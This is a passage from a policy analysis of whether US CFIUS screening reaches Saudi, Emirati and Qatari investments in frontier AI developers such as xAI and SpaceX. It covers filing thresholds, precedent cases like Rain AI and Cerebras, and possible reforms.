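Export conditions cannot protect the planned data centres from physical attack. The sites are within range of Iranian missiles and drones, a more pressing concern since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. A developer takes on that risk if it relies on computing power in Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia, but not if it accepts only Gulf money and keeps its machines elsewhere.

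## Does US investment screening reach these stakes, and should it?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risk. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its members include other cabinet departments. It can let a deal proceed, negotiate conditions, or recommend that the president block it. Its authority over a deal depends more on the rights the investor gets than on the amount invested, so most Gulf stakes in frontier AI developers probably fall outside that authority.

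### What CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of a US business. The definition in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* sets no minimum percentage. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as selling the company's main assets or dismissing its senior managers. In one official example, a foreign fund that buys 7% of a company along with the right to cancel its significant contracts has control. In another, an investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not.

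Foreign investors who act in concert can jointly control a company, even if their arrangement is informal. CFIUS could treat Prince Alwaleed, Kingdom Holding, PIF and Humain as a group if they coordinated. Together they have only about 0.4% of SpaceX's votes, so they would also need some special contractual power to control the company.

A 2018 law extended CFIUS's reach to smaller investments in sensitive businesses. These are companies that develop or make critical technology, perform certain functions for critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data about US citizens. The investment must also give the foreign investor at least one of the rights in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*:

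- access to important technical information that is not public
- a board seat, an observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate someone to the board
- a part in decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares

CFIUS has no power over an investor with neither control nor any of these rights, however much its shares are worth. In an example from the regulations, a foreign company buys 7% of a sensitive business on the open market, purely as a passive investment, and CFIUS cannot review the purchase. The label "passive" is not enough by itself, because under CustomsMobile's *§ 800.243 Solely for the purpose of passive investment*, the investor must also have no other purpose and do nothing inconsistent with being passive.

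AI developers do not automatically count as critical-technology businesses. eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* defines these technologies by existing control lists, which cover weapons, certain export-controlled goods, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and some emerging technologies, so an AI model counts only if it is on one of those lists. In 2024 none clearly included a model like Grok, and the US government later dropped its plan to control model weights. xAI may still have qualified as a sensitive business because of the personal data it held. SpaceX clearly qualifies as a critical-technology business because the weapons list covers rockets, so xAI's investors have owned shares in one since the two companies merged in February 2026.

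The control lists also affect what counts as technical information. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.232 Material nonpublic technical information* gives the example of a company that tells an investor it has finished a prototype but shares no technical details. This does not count, because the information is not necessary to develop or make a critical technology. An investor who learned how xAI trained Grok in 2024 might therefore have fallen outside this part of the rules, even though that knowledge would have been valuable to a rival.

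### When investors must file

Filing is usually voluntary, but companies often file anyway because CFIUS's approval protects a deal from a later review. Two rules make filing compulsory for some deals, normally at least 30 days before the deal closes.

One rule requires a declaration when an investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive US business and a single foreign government holds at least 49% of the votes in that investor. The requirement is in eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, and the percentages are in eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*.

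Kingdom Holding's purchases in 2024 were well below both thresholds. Its first $400 million bought about 1.6% of xAI at a $25 billion valuation, and its second $400 million bought about 0.9% at $45 billion. The combined stake was slightly less than 2.5%, because the second round diluted the shares from the first. A quarter of xAI would have cost more than $11 billion at the later valuation. PIF owned only 16.87% of Kingdom Holding.

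Humain is above the 49% threshold because PIF owns 51% of it and the rules treat a parent company as owning all of a subsidiary. But Humain's $3 billion bought only about 1.2% of xAI, based on the $250 billion valuation in the SpaceX merger.

| | Threshold | Kingdom Holding, 2024 | Humain, Series E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi state's interest in the investor | 49% | 16.87% | 100%, under the parent-company rule |
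| Investor's stake in xAI | 25% | At most 2.5% | About 1.2% |
| Must it file under this rule? | Both thresholds met | No | No |

The rule counts only formal voting interests, so the Saudi government's informal hold over Prince Alwaleed does not count. Counting votes also makes the rule almost useless for SpaceX. Musk has 82.3% of the votes, so a foreign government could buy every share he does not own without reaching the rule's 25% threshold.

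The other compulsory rule has no minimum stake. It applies when the US business makes or develops a critical technology that would need a US licence for export to the investor's country, and the investor gains control or one of the rights listed above. Exporting rocket technology to Saudi Arabia requires a licence, so Kingdom Holding would probably have to file before gaining a seat on SpaceX's board, even with 0.31% of the shares. Existing shareholders can also have to file when their rights change.

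Neither Kingdom Holding nor Humain is publicly known to have such rights. Humain is harder to assess because it also has a data-centre agreement with xAI. If that agreement gives Humain access to technical details, CFIUS would have to decide whether the access came with the shares or only with the commercial contract.

Changes in export controls can affect who must file under this rule. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) reported in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that Washington had significantly relaxed AI export controls on the UAE. If a technology no longer needs a licence for export there, Emirati investors in the company that makes it may no longer have to file. But the rule disregards most licence exceptions, so an exception for the UAE would usually not remove the duty to file.

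No public record shows that CFIUS reviewed Kingdom Holding's purchases or Humain's, but a review may still have taken place. CFIUS rarely confirms its reviews and can examine deals that have already closed, as Fortune (2022) reported during Musk's purchase of Twitter. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a deal that CFIUS cleared without announcing it from one that nobody filed.

### What screening has done to Gulf investors

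The Twitter purchase brought the most public demand for a review of Kingdom Holding. In October 2022, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy (2022) asked CFIUS to examine the Saudi and Qatari stakes, which he put at about 5% of the new ownership. He feared that Saudi Arabia could use its influence, or access to user data, to silence critics. Murphy also noted that CFIUS can review non-controlling stakes in companies with sensitive data, though this applies only if the investors have one of the listed rights. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Senator wants Twitter probe by CFIUS* (2022) questioned whether CFIUS had jurisdiction.

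The government's response was confused. President Biden said that Musk's ties with other countries were "worthy of being looked at". Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen then told CBS that she saw no basis for a review. On 30 November she said she had misspoken and that CFIUS should look if there were risks, but she refused to say what it was examining (Condon and Korte, 2022, *Janet Yellen changes course and says she 'misspoke'*). Treasury officials had reportedly asked Twitter about its confidential agreements with investors. The government has announced no finding, and the prince and Kingdom Holding kept their shares.

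CFIUS took a much harder line with Rain AI, a Californian start-up that designed AI chips. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco's investment arm, was a lead investor in Rain's $25 million funding round in 2022. CFIUS told the fund to undo the investment, and the fund sold its shares to a Silicon Valley firm, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). The whole round was less than 1% of what Humain later put into xAI, so CFIUS can force an investor out of even a small investment when it has jurisdiction and sees a risk. Prosperity7's rights in Rain are not public, so it is hard to say how similar its investment was to a passive stake.

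Cerebras, another Californian designer of AI chips, got more than 80% of its revenue from G42, which also agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras's shares. The two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS. They later changed the deal to non-voting shares, argued that it no longer needed a review, and asked to withdraw their notice. CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025) reported that CFIUS was still considering that request in March 2025, about six months after they made it.

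At the end of that month, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS. By December, G42 was no longer on its list of investors, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). Although G42 had given up votes, the process was still slow and delayed Cerebras's stock market listing. But Cerebras relied heavily on one foreign customer, which set the case apart from an ordinary minority investment.

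These reviews took place while Washington was worried about Gulf ties to China. Bloomberg Law's *Mideast Wealth Funds Draw Greater US Scrutiny Over China Ties* (2023) reported that CFIUS was examining more than half a dozen acquisitions by Gulf investors, including PIF and Mubadala. CFIUS asked to see the internal books of several funds, which resisted opening their full records to a foreign government. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said his country was working closely with CFIUS and protecting sensitive technology.

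Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official at the Center for a New American Security, expected some Gulf technology investments to go through CFIUS even if it eventually approved them. Emirati investors filed six notices with CFIUS in 2022, up from none in 2021, and Saudi investors filed four, up from three.

Rain and Cerebras both designed chips, which export controls cover much more clearly than they cover AI models. No publicly known CFIUS order has made a Gulf investor sell shares in a frontier AI developer.

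### Faster approval since 2025

In February 2025, President Trump ordered a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries. The policy explicitly included sovereign wealth funds and advanced technology, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but required investors to avoid partnering with US adversaries. In May, the Treasury announced the Known Investor Program, under which CFIUS collects information about frequent investors before they file a particular deal.

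The programme is still a pilot. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official responsible for investment security, expected it to launch in early 2027, according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026). He argued that CFIUS could work faster if it already knew the investor and could focus on the terms of each deal. The programme will not formally shorten the timetable, and CFIUS says its jurisdiction will stay the same.

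The Treasury's proposed criteria do not limit the programme to particular countries. They consider an investor's history with CFIUS and ties to adversary countries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Applicants would disclose their partners and business in those countries, foreign government subsidies, and where they get hardware and software. CFIUS wanted close to the same information from Gulf funds in 2023, but the funds would now volunteer it in exchange for faster reviews.

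The participants' names are confidential, so it isn't known whether any Gulf fund is among them. PIF or Mubadala could benefit because they invest often and sometimes seek significant rights. Kingdom Holding would gain little unless it started making investments that needed a review.

Political pressure to approve deals is a larger concern than the questionnaire. The Treasury runs CFIUS for an administration that is seeking Gulf money, and the UAE alone has promised $1.4 trillion. Officials could collect excellent information about an investor and still hesitate to block its investment.

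### Should screening reach further?

Elly Rostoum, a senior fellow at the think tank CEPA, argues that Washington pays too little attention to who finances the companies that the US military relies on. She counts $10.5 trillion in investment pledges since 2025, 51% of it from foreign government investors, and warns that private equity funds do not have to reveal whose money they invest. But the pledges overstate what has arrived, since new foreign direct investment in the United States was $232.2 billion in 2025. Rostoum accepts that some of the promised money may never come.

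Rostoum's point about opaque ownership is stronger than her evidence of foreign influence. Her main example, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, shows how much power a private developer can have over military AI. But she does not show that a foreign shareholder affected Anthropic's position.

SpaceX is better evidence that ownership can be hard to trace. In February 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim asked the defence secretary whether his department knew how much Chinese money was in the company, which had more than $3 billion in defence contracts. The senators acknowledged that no public information showed what percentage Chinese investors owned or whether those investors had any influence (Warren's office, *Warren, Kim Warn That Undisclosed Investments in SpaceX by Chinese Interests*, 2026).

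In June, ProPublica published details from a private list of investors who had bought into SpaceX through a US firm, Tomales Bay Capital. At least a dozen had addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. Funds affiliated with Bracket Capital, which has money from Qatar's royal family, invested about $48 million between 2017 and 2020. The records do not show whether that money came from the royal family or another client.

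Sarah Bauerle Danzman, an Indiana University professor who used to examine foreign investments for the State Department, told ProPublica that the main question was whether the China-based investors had received nonpublic information. A lawyer for Tomales Bay said they had seen only fund accounts and valuations. But the firm's head had promised one potential Chinese investor visits to SpaceX and interviews with the company's finance chief. If the investors received only accounts and valuations, CFIUS probably couldn't review their indirect stakes. It could have jurisdiction if they received technical information, but it would first have to find out who they were.

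SpaceX excluded investors from China and Hong Kong from its stock market offering, and OpenAI was likely to do the same, according to The Business Times' *China investors being shut out* (2026). Gulf investors faced no such exclusion. Companies can choose their buyers in an offering but have much less control over who buys shares once trading begins.

A dispute over Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery has tested the argument against reviewing passive Gulf investments. The Saudi, Abu Dhabi and Qatari sovereign funds were to provide $24 billion. Paramount's executives said that CFIUS had no jurisdiction because the funds had given up board seats and all other governance rights. In June 2026, Warren and three other Democrats demanded a full review anyway, citing the companies' data on millions of Americans and the law's provision against deals designed to evade review. Senator Cory Booker's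 office added in a letter that investors could have financial leverage without votes.

The lawmakers were right that CFIUS should check whether a supposedly passive investor has other rights. If it has none, the regulations do not cover its stake. Morgan Lewis' *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026) notes that sovereign funds may keep indirect investments passive to limit CFIUS's jurisdiction. Though this may look like evasion, it serves the purpose of the rules because the investor gives up the access that worries the government. But passivity does not reduce the leverage Amodei described, which comes from a company's hope of raising more money.

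Neither Rostoum nor these lawmakers proposed a screening rule specifically for AI developers. One option would be to make developers disclose every foreign state investor whose stake exceeds a low threshold, and any special rights that investor holds. This would reveal the size of the MGX and QIA stakes and cost far less than reviewing every investment. The rule would need to cover investors behind private funds, or it would miss cases like the Qatari money in SpaceX.

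Lowering the 25% filing threshold would be a less targeted change. A threshold of 1% would cover Humain's investment in xAI, but not PIF's stake in SpaceX unless the rule counted shares instead of votes. It still wouldn't cover Kingdom Holding, because PIF's interest in the company is far below 49%. Congress would also have to decide whether CFIUS should review stakes that carry no special rights. Reviewing them would bring many harmless investments into a process that delayed Cerebras for months.

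Britain also sets a substantial threshold for mandatory notification. Under its National Security and Investment Act, investors must notify the government when they acquire more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company in certain sectors, including some kinds of AI, but ministers can examine smaller stakes that give an investor material influence.

A narrower reform would add frontier model weights and the methods for training them to the technologies that CFIUS protects. CFIUS could then review even a tiny stake if it came with access to them, while purely financial investors could keep buying shares without a review. Developers would need a precise definition, since one that covered ordinary machine-learning research would force them to treat routine discussions with investors as a security matter.
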